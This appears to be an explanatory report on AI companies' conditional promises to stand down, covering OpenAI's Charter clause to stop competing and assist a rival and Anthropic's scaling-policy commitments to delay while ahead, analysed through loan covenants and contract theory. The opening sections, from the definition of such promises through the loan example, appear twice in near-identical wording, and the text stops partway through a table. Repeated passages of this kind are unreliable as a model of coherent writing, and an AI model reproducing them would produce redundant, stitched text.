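# Promises by AI companies to stand down when someone is far ahead or close to AGI: measuring, verifying and enforcing the trigger

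## What a promise to stand down consists of

A few companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have promised to stand down, meaning to stop, delay or hand over their own development work, if a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to help that rival instead. Anthropic promised to delay its own work while it is ahead. Lenders and arms control negotiators have written triggers into agreements for decades, and they know that people who agreed on the wording often disagree later about whether the condition has been met. This problem is probably worse for AI, because there is no accepted measure of how far ahead a company is or how close it is to AGI.

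Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most contested of those things. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition comes with no test. It is unclear which humans a system has to outperform, and whether "most" work means most kinds of task or most of the money people earn from work. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra fitted the definition, according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. If even he leaves that question to users, a rival or a court has little basis for deciding it.

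The companies at issue are the frontier developers, which build systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them, though xAI has had mixed results. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Musk said in February 2026 that xAI would merge with his rocket company SpaceX. These companies release models at very short intervals. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week as Astra, so a company that was ahead at the start of that week might have had trouble showing that it was still ahead at the end.

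### Why a company would promise this, and why outsiders doubt it

OpenAI said in its Charter that it made this promise because it feared the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building safe AGI. A developer that cares above all about arriving first therefore has a reason to skip safety work. A race among such developers also leaves less time for research on making these systems do what people intend, and draws money and staff away from that research.

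*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) classes a race to cut corners on safety as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it gains by defecting. Ordinary competition often has the same structure. Sellers in a price war would all prefer prices to stay high, but customers benefit when they fall, which is one reason antitrust law protects competition. When AI companies cut corners on safety, though, the public loses too, and the companies end up with less safety than they would have chosen. A company that promises to stand down is trying to break this pattern on its own. If it drops out or slows down, the others have less reason to hurry.

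That only works if the others believe the promise, and they have good reason not to. A company gives up almost nothing by keeping the promise in ordinary years. It gives up the most when the promise applies, because by then either a rival is about to win or the company itself holds a lead that its investors have paid for. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more generally that even a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement.

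*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models an AI race in which pairs of developers may sign a safety commitment or openly stay out of it. Commitments raised safety where the group needed it, because developers who signed and then took risks were penalized, and those who stayed out had identified themselves as risk-takers, so others could respond to them. The model covers two parties at a time, while the real race has at least five. It also assumes that a breach is recognizable. This assumption matters a great deal for a conditional promise, because a reluctant company can avoid standing down without breaking its word if it concludes, honestly or not, that the condition does not yet hold.

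### Five parts of a promise

Any promise to stand down breaks into five parts, and a gap in one of them can be enough to make the promise unworkable.

1. The quantity named: what the condition is about, such as closeness to AGI, a lead over rivals, or a model's ability to do some particular harm.
2. The proxy: something observable, such as a test score, that people use in place of the quantity.
3. The decider: the person or body whose finding settles whether the condition holds.
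4. The action owed: what the company must then do, and for how long.
5. The way out or penalty: how the company may escape the obligation, and what happens to it if it simply fails to perform.

A business loan has all five. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from a bank and agrees to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). Such limits, called financial covenants, are common. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, found a maximum ratio of debt to EBITDA in 7,544 loans to American companies between 1994 and 2005, making it the most common covenant in their data.

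The quantity the bank cares about is the prospect of repayment. Many loan agreements name it outright, in a catch-all clause that lets the lender call in the loan if it believes in good faith that this prospect has worsened, as Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, describe. The ratio is the proxy. Even so humble a proxy needs careful drafting, since "debt" may mean long-term debt, short-term debt, secured debt or all debt, depending on the loan. (Chava and Roberts left such covenants out of their own statistical tests and used limits on net worth and on the ratio of current assets to current liabilities, because accountants measure those in a standard way.)

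The borrower does the calculations and reports them to the bank, often every quarter, and must report any breach at once. The bank then decides how to respond, and a court can settle the matter if the two sides dispute the finding. The bank may demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, but it seldom does. Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023), in *Losing Control?*, explain that lenders usually look more closely at the borrower and then excuse the breach for a fixed period, sometimes in return for a higher interest rate, a smaller credit line or a forced sale of assets. More than half the breaches they studied led to no consequential change in the loan.

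The threat still has an effect. Chava and Roberts found that companies cut their capital spending by about 13% from its earlier level after breaching a covenant. I think we can infer from this literature that the arrangement's strength comes from who holds the power to act.

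## What a promise to stand down consists of

A few AI companies have promised to stand down, meaning to stop, delay or hand over their own development work, if a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to artificial general intelligence first, and to help that rival instead. Anthropic promised to delay its own work while it is ahead. Lenders and arms control negotiators have written triggers into agreements for decades, and they know that people who agreed on the wording often disagree later about whether the condition has been met. This problem is probably worse for AI, because there is no accepted way to measure conditions such as being ahead or being close to artificial general intelligence.

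Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most contested of those things. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition includes no test, and it is unclear which humans a system has to outperform or whether "most" work is measured by kinds of task or by earnings. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra fitted the definition (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). If OpenAI's president leaves that question to users, a rival or a court has little basis for answering it.

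The companies at issue are frontier developers, which build systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that xAI has had mixed results and that Musk said in February 2026 it would merge with his rocket company, SpaceX. Releases come close together. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week as Astra, so a company that was ahead at the start of that week might have had trouble showing it by the end.

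### Why a company would promise this, and why outsiders doubt it

OpenAI said in its Charter that it made this promise because it feared the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building safe AGI. A developer that cares most about being first therefore has a reason to skip safety work. A race among such developers leaves less time, money and staff for research on making these systems do what people intend.

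*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) classes the race to cut corners on safety as a collective action problem, in which the companies would all gain if they all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. Much ordinary competition, such as a price war, has the same structure. The sellers would all prefer that prices stayed high, but customers benefit when they fall, which is one reason antitrust law protects competition. But a race to cut corners on safety hurts the public too, and leaves the companies with less safety than they themselves would have chosen. A company that promises to stand down is trying to break this pattern on its own, because if it drops out or slows down, the others have less reason to hurry.

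That only works if the others believe the promise, and they have good reason not to. A company gives up almost nothing by keeping the promise in ordinary years. It gives up the most when the promise applies, because it is then either losing to a rival or holding a lead that its investors have paid for. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the general point that even a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to keep up its safety standards unless an outsider can enforce them.

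*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) gives some formal support for this. It models an AI race in which pairs of developers may sign a safety commitment or openly stay out of it. Commitments raised safety where the group needed it, for two reasons. Developers who signed and then took risks suffered a penalty, and developers who stayed out revealed themselves as risk-takers, so others could respond to them. The model covers two parties at a time, while the real race has at least five. It also assumes that people can recognize a breach. That assumption matters a lot when a promise is conditional, because a reluctant company can conclude, honestly or not, that the condition does not yet hold, and so need not break its word.

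### Five parts of a promise

Any promise to stand down breaks into five parts, and a gap in one of them can be enough to make the promise unworkable.

1. The quantity named: what the condition is about, such as closeness to AGI, a lead over rivals, or a model's ability to do some particular harm.
2. The proxy: something observable, such as a test score, that people use in place of the quantity.
3. The decider: the person or body whose finding settles whether the condition holds.
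4. The action owed: what the company must then do, and for how long.
5. The way out or penalty: how the company may escape the obligation, and what happens to it if it simply fails to perform.

A business loan has all five. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from a bank and agrees to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). Such limits, called financial covenants, are very common. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) found a maximum debt-to-EBITDA ratio in 7,544 loans to American companies between 1994 and 2005, more than any other covenant in its data.

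The quantity the bank cares about is the prospect of repayment. Many loan agreements name it outright, in a catch-all clause that lets the lender call in the loan if it believes in good faith that this prospect has worsened, as Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, describe. The ratio is the proxy. Even so humble a proxy needs careful drafting, since "debt" may mean long-term debt, short-term debt, secured debt or all debt, depending on the loan. (Chava and Roberts kept such covenants out of their own statistical tests. They used limits on net worth and on the ratio of current assets to current liabilities, because accountants measure those in a standard way.)

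The borrower does the calculation and reports it to the bank, often every quarter, and must tell the bank at once of any breach. The bank then decides how to respond, and the two sides can go to court if they dispute the finding. The bank may demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, but it seldom does. Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023), in *Losing Control?*, explain that lenders usually examine the borrower more closely and then excuse the breach for a fixed period, sometimes in return for a higher interest rate, a smaller credit line or a forced sale of assets. More than half the breaches they studied brought no consequential change to the loan. The threat still affects borrowers. Chava and Roberts found that companies cut their capital spending by about 13% from its earlier level after breaching a covenant.

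A loan covenant works largely because the bank stands to lose if a breach goes unnoticed and has the power to call the loan. In a summary of their research, Griffin and colleagues describe the purpose of a covenant as giving control to whichever party has the strongest incentive to decide well when the borrower's own incentives start to go wrong. When an AI company publishes a promise by itself, nobody is in the bank's position unless a law or agreement puts somebody there. The company decides what to measure, picks the proxy, judges the result, and can also stop mentioning the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's principles of April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for a rival.

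### Kinds of trigger

A relative trigger depends on where a company stands compared with its rivals. The OpenAI and Anthropic promises each contain one, but OpenAI's applies to a company that has fallen behind and Anthropic's to a company in front. A danger threshold depends only on what the company's own model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it might find and exploit unknown security holes in well-defended systems with nobody guiding each step. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after concluding that the model could reach that level.

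The difference matters most for the evidence each trigger requires. A company can check a danger threshold by testing its own model. To apply a relative trigger, it also has to know how good its rivals' systems are, including unreleased ones, and rivals have little reason to tell it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that racing is likely to make companies more secretive. A relative trigger is therefore hardest to check during a race, which is when it is meant to apply. A danger threshold avoids that problem but doesn't end the race, so a less careful competitor may overtake a company that pauses.

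Triggers also differ in how much interpretation they need. A formula trigger applies when published numbers cross a fixed line, like the ratio of four in the loan. A judgement trigger uses general words, such as "significant lead", that somebody has to interpret. Lawyers call the first kind a rule, such as a speed limit, and the second a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because the people writing them have to work out beforehand where the line should go. Standards cost more later, both for people interpreting them to decide how to act and for the adjudicator applying them to past conduct. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can learn at little cost how it applies to what they are about to do.

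Scott and Triantis apply this to contracts and ask who picks the proxy, and when. The parties pick it at signing if the contract calls for a widget weighing ten pounds, but a court picks it at trial if the contract calls for a widget of merchantable quality. In one case they discuss, the brewer Falstaff had bought most of another brewer's distribution network and promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high. The judge decided what "best efforts" required by looking at the sales of two comparable brewers.

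Formulas go out of date. Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil tied the price of jet fuel to a published listing for one grade of crude oil. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, government regulation stopped the listing from following the market, and the court declined to choose a substitute. Scott and Triantis suggest that the companies could have named the listing "or any other appropriate index". Loan agreements similarly combine specific covenants with a catch-all clause. The clause covers misbehavior that nobody thought to list, and the covenants limit how far a court can stretch it.

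Two considerations favor general wording in a promise to stand down. Drafting a precise rule is worth the effort when people apply it every day, as drivers do a speed limit, but a stand-down trigger may apply once or never. And an author in 2018 could hardly have known which test of AI ability would be informative in 2026. But somebody has to interpret general wording later, and Scott and Triantis warn that a court's hindsight may be a disadvantage when the party who made the promise has to act before much of the uncertainty has cleared. A company deciding whether to stand down is in that position. A court ruling two years later that the company should have stopped would come too late to slow the race.

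### False alarms and missed triggers

A false alarm happens when people act on a trigger although the condition does not hold. A missed trigger is the opposite error: the condition holds and nobody acts. Because a proxy follows its quantity imperfectly, moving the line to reduce one error increases the other. Griffin and colleagues assume that lenders and borrowers set the line so as to minimize the expected total cost of both, which one can write as

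p × (1 − T) × M + (1 − p) × F × A

where p is the chance that the condition really holds, T the chance that the trigger catches it when it does, F the chance that the trigger goes off when it does not, M the cost of a missed trigger and A the cost of a false alarm. The best line is the one at which a slight tightening would add as much in false alarms as it saved in missed triggers. Only a better proxy, one that separates the two situations more cleanly, can reduce both errors together.

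Loans are one of the few cases where this can be measured. Griffin and colleagues counted a breach as a false alarm if the lender merely waived it, and counted a trigger as missed if a company went bankrupt within a year without having breached a covenant. By that measure, F (the share of sound companies that breach) fell from over 5% in the late 1990s to under 0.5% by 2019, while T (the share of distressed companies that breach) fell from above 70% to nearly 50%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 borrowers are really in distress. At the earlier rates, about 35 of the 50 breach a covenant, but so do about 48 of the 950 sound companies, so most breaches are false alarms. At the later rates, only about 25 of the 50 breach, but only about 5 sound companies do. The researchers attribute the shift mainly to lenders and borrowers becoming more willing to miss some cases in return for fewer pointless breaches,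 and partly to slightly better proxies.

Nobody could do this calculation for a promise to stand down. Griffin and colleagues began with filings from 9,618 companies over 23 years, and AI has no comparable record from which to estimate T or F. A company that stands down on a false alarm also falls behind its competitors, whereas much of the harm from a missed trigger would fall on the public. A company that chooses its own trigger based on its own losses will therefore tend to choose one that seldom applies. False alarms can also harm the public, since a careful company that withdraws by mistake may leave a careless one to continue without it.

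How tight a trigger can be depends on what the company must do once it is met. Dichev and Skinner (2002) found that lenders set covenants tightly and use them as "trip wires", and that breaches are frequent and often unrelated to financial distress. This works for lenders because a breach usually starts a conversation, and they can waive a mistaken one the same month. A company that has handed its work to a competitor cannot easily take it back. If the only action promised is to stop, nobody will act without strong proof. A promise that first required the company to show its evidence to an outside evaluator could take effect much earlier and on weaker signs.

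## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

In one paragraph of its Charter, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". It plans to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements" and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as one example of a trigger. People often call this the merge-and-assist clause, although the Charter doesn't mention merging.

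### What the words leave open

OpenAI did not explain whose values a "value-aligned" project has to share. It probably meant its own, which the Charter lists as spreading the benefits of AGI widely, avoiding undue concentration of power, doing safety research and cooperating with other institutions. A competitor that wanted a rival to fail this test could probably find a reason. "Safety-conscious" is even looser, because a company can be conscious of safety and still run an unsafe project, and the Charter includes no test, such as an outside audit, that would reveal this. It is also unclear whether a "project" could be a government program or one division of a large company. The Charter names no one to decide these questions, so by default the decision falls to OpenAI, which would have to stop competing if it found that a rival qualified.

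The Charter is just as vague about what OpenAI would have to do. When OpenAI wrote it, OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab, and to stop competing would mostly have meant dropping some research. Today it could mean ending the training of new models, taking ChatGPT off the market, or forgoing only the last step to AGI while selling everything else. Assistance could range from lending a few safety researchers to handing over all the company's computing power. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) describes the clause as "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them", which could mean helping with safety work alone. OpenAI also set no end date, so it is unclear whether it could start competing again if the rival stalled or dropped its safety policies a year later. A reluctant board could also use the Charter's next paragraph as an excuse never to stop, because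 OpenAI wrote there that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society.

The rival has to want OpenAI's help and accept its terms, and OpenAI can hold out for better terms without openly breaking its promise. Bargaining would start when the rival was near its goal and perhaps had little use for help. But two companies could sign an agreement years in advance, while neither knew which of them would be ahead. They could use it to fill the other gaps in the promise by choosing a test and an outside party to decide whether it has been met.

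OpenAI wrote that a "typical" trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success, so nobody can treat that as the agreed threshold. The example is also incomplete, because "success" could mean building AGI, building it safely, or building it before OpenAI does.

### Close, or closer than OpenAI?

The hardest phrase to apply is "comes close to building AGI before we do". It could mean that a rival is close to AGI, regardless of OpenAI's own progress, or that a rival is closer than OpenAI. Journalists have tended to assume the second meaning. Euronews described a project that "comes closer to building AGI", and Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, wrote of rivals that "came closer to safely building AGI first". The sample trigger suggests the first, since it involves only the rival's chance of success.

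Suppose OpenAI and one rival each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. If the promise only requires the rival to be close to AGI, OpenAI must stop competing and assist it, because 60% is better than even. If the promise requires the rival to be closer than OpenAI, OpenAI has no such obligation, because the two are tied.

If the rival had signed the same promise, and both companies took its trigger to mean "a rival is close", both would stop and each would owe its staff and computers to a project that had just shut down. They could avoid this by merging their projects, which would at least end the race between them, but they would still have to decide who ran the merged project, and the clause has no rule for breaking a tie.

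The problem goes away if "success" means building AGI before OpenAI does. If the two 60% chances are independent, the chance that at least one company succeeds within two years is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. Each is equally likely to be first, so the rival has a 42% chance of being first, which is below the 50% threshold. Two companies can't both have a better-than-even chance of being first, so they could never owe each other assistance.

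The table below applies these three meanings to other pairs of chances. It assumes that the companies succeed or fail independently and that each one's chance of finishing stays steady over the two years. The last column gives the rival's chance of finishing first.

| Rival's chance within two years | OpenAI's chance | "A rival is close" | "A rival is closer than OpenAI" | "A rival will probably be first" |
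|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Yield | Carry on | Carry on (42%) |
| 60% | 30% | Yield | Yield | Yield (52%) |
| 60% | 80% | Yield | Carry on | Carry on (33%) |
| 40% | 10% | Carry on | Yield | Carry on (38%) |

All three agree only where the rival is both near AGI and well ahead. If the rival's chance of success is 60% and OpenAI's is 80%, "a rival is close" would make OpenAI abandon a race it was winning, which would surprise its investors. If the rival's chance is 40% and OpenAI's is 10%, "a rival is closer" would make OpenAI assist a project that will probably not succeed in the period. Requiring the rival to be both close and closer would avoid that result. A more serious fault of the comparison is that it requires nothing of two companies that are level, which is probably when both have most reason to cut corners.

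This arithmetic assumes the chances are known. Suppose instead that OpenAI asked three forecasters for the rival's chance of building AGI within two years, and they answered 35%, 50% and 70%. The condition would not hold using the median forecast, 50%, which is only even, but it would hold using the average, which is just under 52%. OpenAI could therefore choose the result by choosing how to combine the forecasts. If the chance of success is steady over time, the three answers put the point of even odds about 39, 24 and 14 months away, a spread roughly as long as the two-year period the test covers. The forecasters may also mean different things by AGI. Waiting would not settle who was right either. If the rival had not built AGI after two years, the forecaster who answered 70% could fairly reply that there had always been a 30% chance of that.

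### Who wanted the clause, and the Microsoft deal

OpenAI published the Charter without naming an author and credited feedback from "many people internal and external to OpenAI". The best evidence about the clause's origin comes from the notes of Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on more than 200 pages of them for a 2026 New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* According to Tech Brew, the notes show that Amodei argued for putting the clause in the Charter. It is less certain whether he also chose its wording.

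The clause soon conflicted with OpenAI's need for money. In 2019, as OpenAI changed from a nonprofit to a company with capped profits, Microsoft was negotiating an investment in it. According to the New Yorker article, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Amodei gave Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a ranked list of safety demands with keeping the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Amodei says Altman denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud, until a colleague confirmed it. Altman says he does not remember this.

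Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor, so his account deserves some caution, though he made the notes while at OpenAI. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, also lists Altman's lack of transparency about the Microsoft deal as one thing that alarmed Amodei before he left to found Anthropic.

Although Microsoft could block a merger, OpenAI could still have kept its promise by ceasing to compete and lending its researchers to a rival. But merging is the most complete way to assist another company, and the provision gave that decision to an investor whose return depended on OpenAI doing well. The Charter's wording did not change, so an outsider reading it could not have known that Microsoft had this power. Four years later, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still presented the promise as part of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

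### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

OpenAI's board removed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* (The Information) cites a person with direct knowledge who described the approach as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to take Altman's job. *Google-backed Anthropic's CEO declines OpenAI's offer for merger* (Robson, 2023) cites two people interviewed by Reuters who said Amodei turned down both the job and the merger.

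Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the directors who removed Altman, described the talks under oath in October 2025, in a lawsuit Elon Musk had brought against Altman and others. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he recalls a proposal to merge the companies and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He did not know which side made first contact. On a call with the board, Amodei and his colleagues were excited about the idea but raised practical challenges. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it", while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Helen Toner most of all. The talks lasted "extremely briefly" and ended because of obstacles he could not identify.

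Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes a reply from Toner, who also sat on the board. She denied having arranged the call and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger.

Nobody appears to have invoked the clause. Sutskever did not mention it in his testimony about the talks, and neither he nor the news reports suggest that the board had judged Anthropic to be close to AGI. Toner (2023) wrote at the time that the directors had acted because they could not supervise the company effectively, and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". The simplest explanation for the talks is that the board needed a new chief executive quickly and Amodei knew the company.

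The episode is still the best indication of what carrying out the promise would be like. A merger under the rival's leadership is about as much assistance as one company can give another, and this one collapsed almost at once. Microsoft could have stopped the merger alone if it still had the power it obtained in 2019. The staff could have stopped it too, because a board cannot make researchers help a rival if they refuse. Robson reported that almost all of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to quit after Altman's removal.

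The directors and executives also disagreed about what the company was for. Sutskever testified that the executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. OpenAI had written in its Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve it, which gave her view some support. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that point the answer was "definitely" no. Any board that tried to use the stop-and-assist clause would have to win this argument, probably against its own executives.

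### The argument that OpenAI should already have yielded

The March 2026 essay *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* argues that the condition now holds and that OpenAI should therefore stop competing. According to a summary on the website daily.dev, it cites Altman's predictions, which had shifted to AGI within roughly two years, as evidence that AGI is near. It also notes that public leaderboards placed OpenAI's best GPT models behind rival models from Anthropic and Google.

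Altman's prediction does not quite fit the Charter's example of a trigger. If "two years" is his median estimate, he puts the chance of AGI by then at about 50%, and the example requires more than that. The example also concerns the chance that one particular rival succeeds, while Altman was predicting when AGI would arrive. A defender of the essay could reasonably answer this second objection that if Altman expects OpenAI to build AGI in two years, and OpenAI is behind, the company in front should be at least as likely to build it by then.

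But that answer relies on leaderboards, which are poor evidence of who is closest to AGI. Chatbot rankings usually reflect which answers users prefer or how models score on sets of test questions, whereas OpenAI defined AGI by economically valuable work, much of which takes weeks and involves other people. Rankings also don't measure how far a model is from AGI. The top three models could all be one year away or all thirty years away and would appear in the same order. Rankings leave out models that a company has built but not released, which may be the closest to AGI. And new models come out so often that the order may change before anyone can act on it.

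The New Yorker reporters made a similar argument from a June 2025 blog post in which Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, they comment that under the Charter this was arguably the moment when OpenAI might stop competing and start working with other companies. Their argument is weaker than the essay's, because Altman was describing progress in AI as a whole, and the clause also requires a rival for OpenAI to assist.

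The rival must also be value-aligned and safety-conscious, which leaderboards don't measure. Anthropic has a fair claim to both. Amodei, the clause's best-known advocate, runs it, and in 2023 OpenAI's board was at least willing to discuss putting Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. OpenAI could dispute the claim by citing *Gods and Demons*, which attributes to Amodei the view that AI development should speed up while adoption is held back. Google's claim is much weaker from OpenAI's perspective. According to the New Yorker, Altman persuaded Musk to contribute to OpenAI's founding by arguing that Google should not be the one to build AI.

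If both rivals did qualify, OpenAI would have to choose between them, since it promised to assist "this project", in the singular. Giving its staff and computers to Anthropic would then help Anthropic race against Google. The clause seems to assume that there are only two competitors, so that the race would end if one withdrew.

So the essay does not establish that OpenAI owes anyone assistance, but it does show that the company is in an awkward position. Its chief executive predicts AGI within a few years but does not discuss the company's published promise in those terms. According to daily.dev, the essay's main point was this gap between founding ideals and commercial incentives.

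### The clause since April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, sets out five principles that guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It leaves out the promise to assist a rival. In *Their principles*, a commentary on the change, caput calls the promise "gone" and counts twelve mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the new text.

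One of those two mentions is in the passage most similar to the old promise. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before "proceeding further with our work". This could involve a pause, but the trigger would be an unsolved problem, which is more like a danger threshold than a test of who is ahead. OpenAI would keep its own project and resume when the problem was solved. Altman also wrote only that the company expects such periods, whereas OpenAI had committed itself to act in the Charter.

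There is a reasonable case for dropping the promise. The promise would have put the resources of two leading companies into one project at the last stage of AGI development, and the new principles start from the fear that a handful of companies will control superintelligence. According to Euronews, Altman had written on his blog earlier that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that "no one" has the ring. This may be why OpenAI dropped the promise, but Altman gave no reason in *Our principles*, even though he committed there to being "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change".

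On August 16, 2026, OpenAI's Charter page still carried the promise in full, with no note that anything had replaced it. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026), published on June 3, had already described the company's work as guided by the five new principles, and in September OpenAI's *Public policy* page listed the same five. OpenAI thus had two public sets of principles that don't refer to each other, and only the Charter includes the promise.

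The promise appears inactive, though OpenAI has not announced its withdrawal. Tech Brew reports that insiders told the New Yorker the Charter no longer guides what the company does. OpenAI's chief executive also left the promise out of a list of guiding principles, so the company is unlikely to follow it when hundreds of billions of dollars are at stake. Any legal force the Charter still has depends partly on the terms that state attorneys general obtained when the company restructured in 2025.

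## Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead

Unlike OpenAI's clause, under which the company gives way when it is behind, Anthropic's promise applies when it is ahead. Anthropic must delay its work if it has, or is about to have, an AI system that can dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise is in an appendix to the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document on catastrophic risks that Anthropic first issued in September 2023 and has revised eight times.

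### What the promise replaced

Before February 2026, Anthropic's duty to hold back a model depended on whether the model crossed a danger threshold, not on who was ahead. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

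Anthropic rewrote the policy in Version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains why. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others kept training and releasing systems with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

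This is the collective action problem again, which justifies a company in not pausing only if a less careful rival would take its place. That justification fails if no rival is close behind or if all its rivals are at least as careful, and Anthropic kept a duty to delay in both cases.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the safety levels implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He did not consider a voluntary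 pause one of the policy's core goals, but he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Karnofsky is right that the old promise had a way out, but Anthropic had to take it publicly, by issuing a new policy and accepting the criticism. Under the new policy, it can avoid a delay by privately deciding that its evidence about rivals is unclear. Still, the new promise is probably easier to believe, because it never requires Anthropic to let a careless competitor overtake it. The change also matters outside Anthropic, since GovAI says company frameworks of this kind have provided a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

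After reading the prospectus for Anthropic's planned sale of shares, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The appendix, titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", covers three situations.

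| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
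| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

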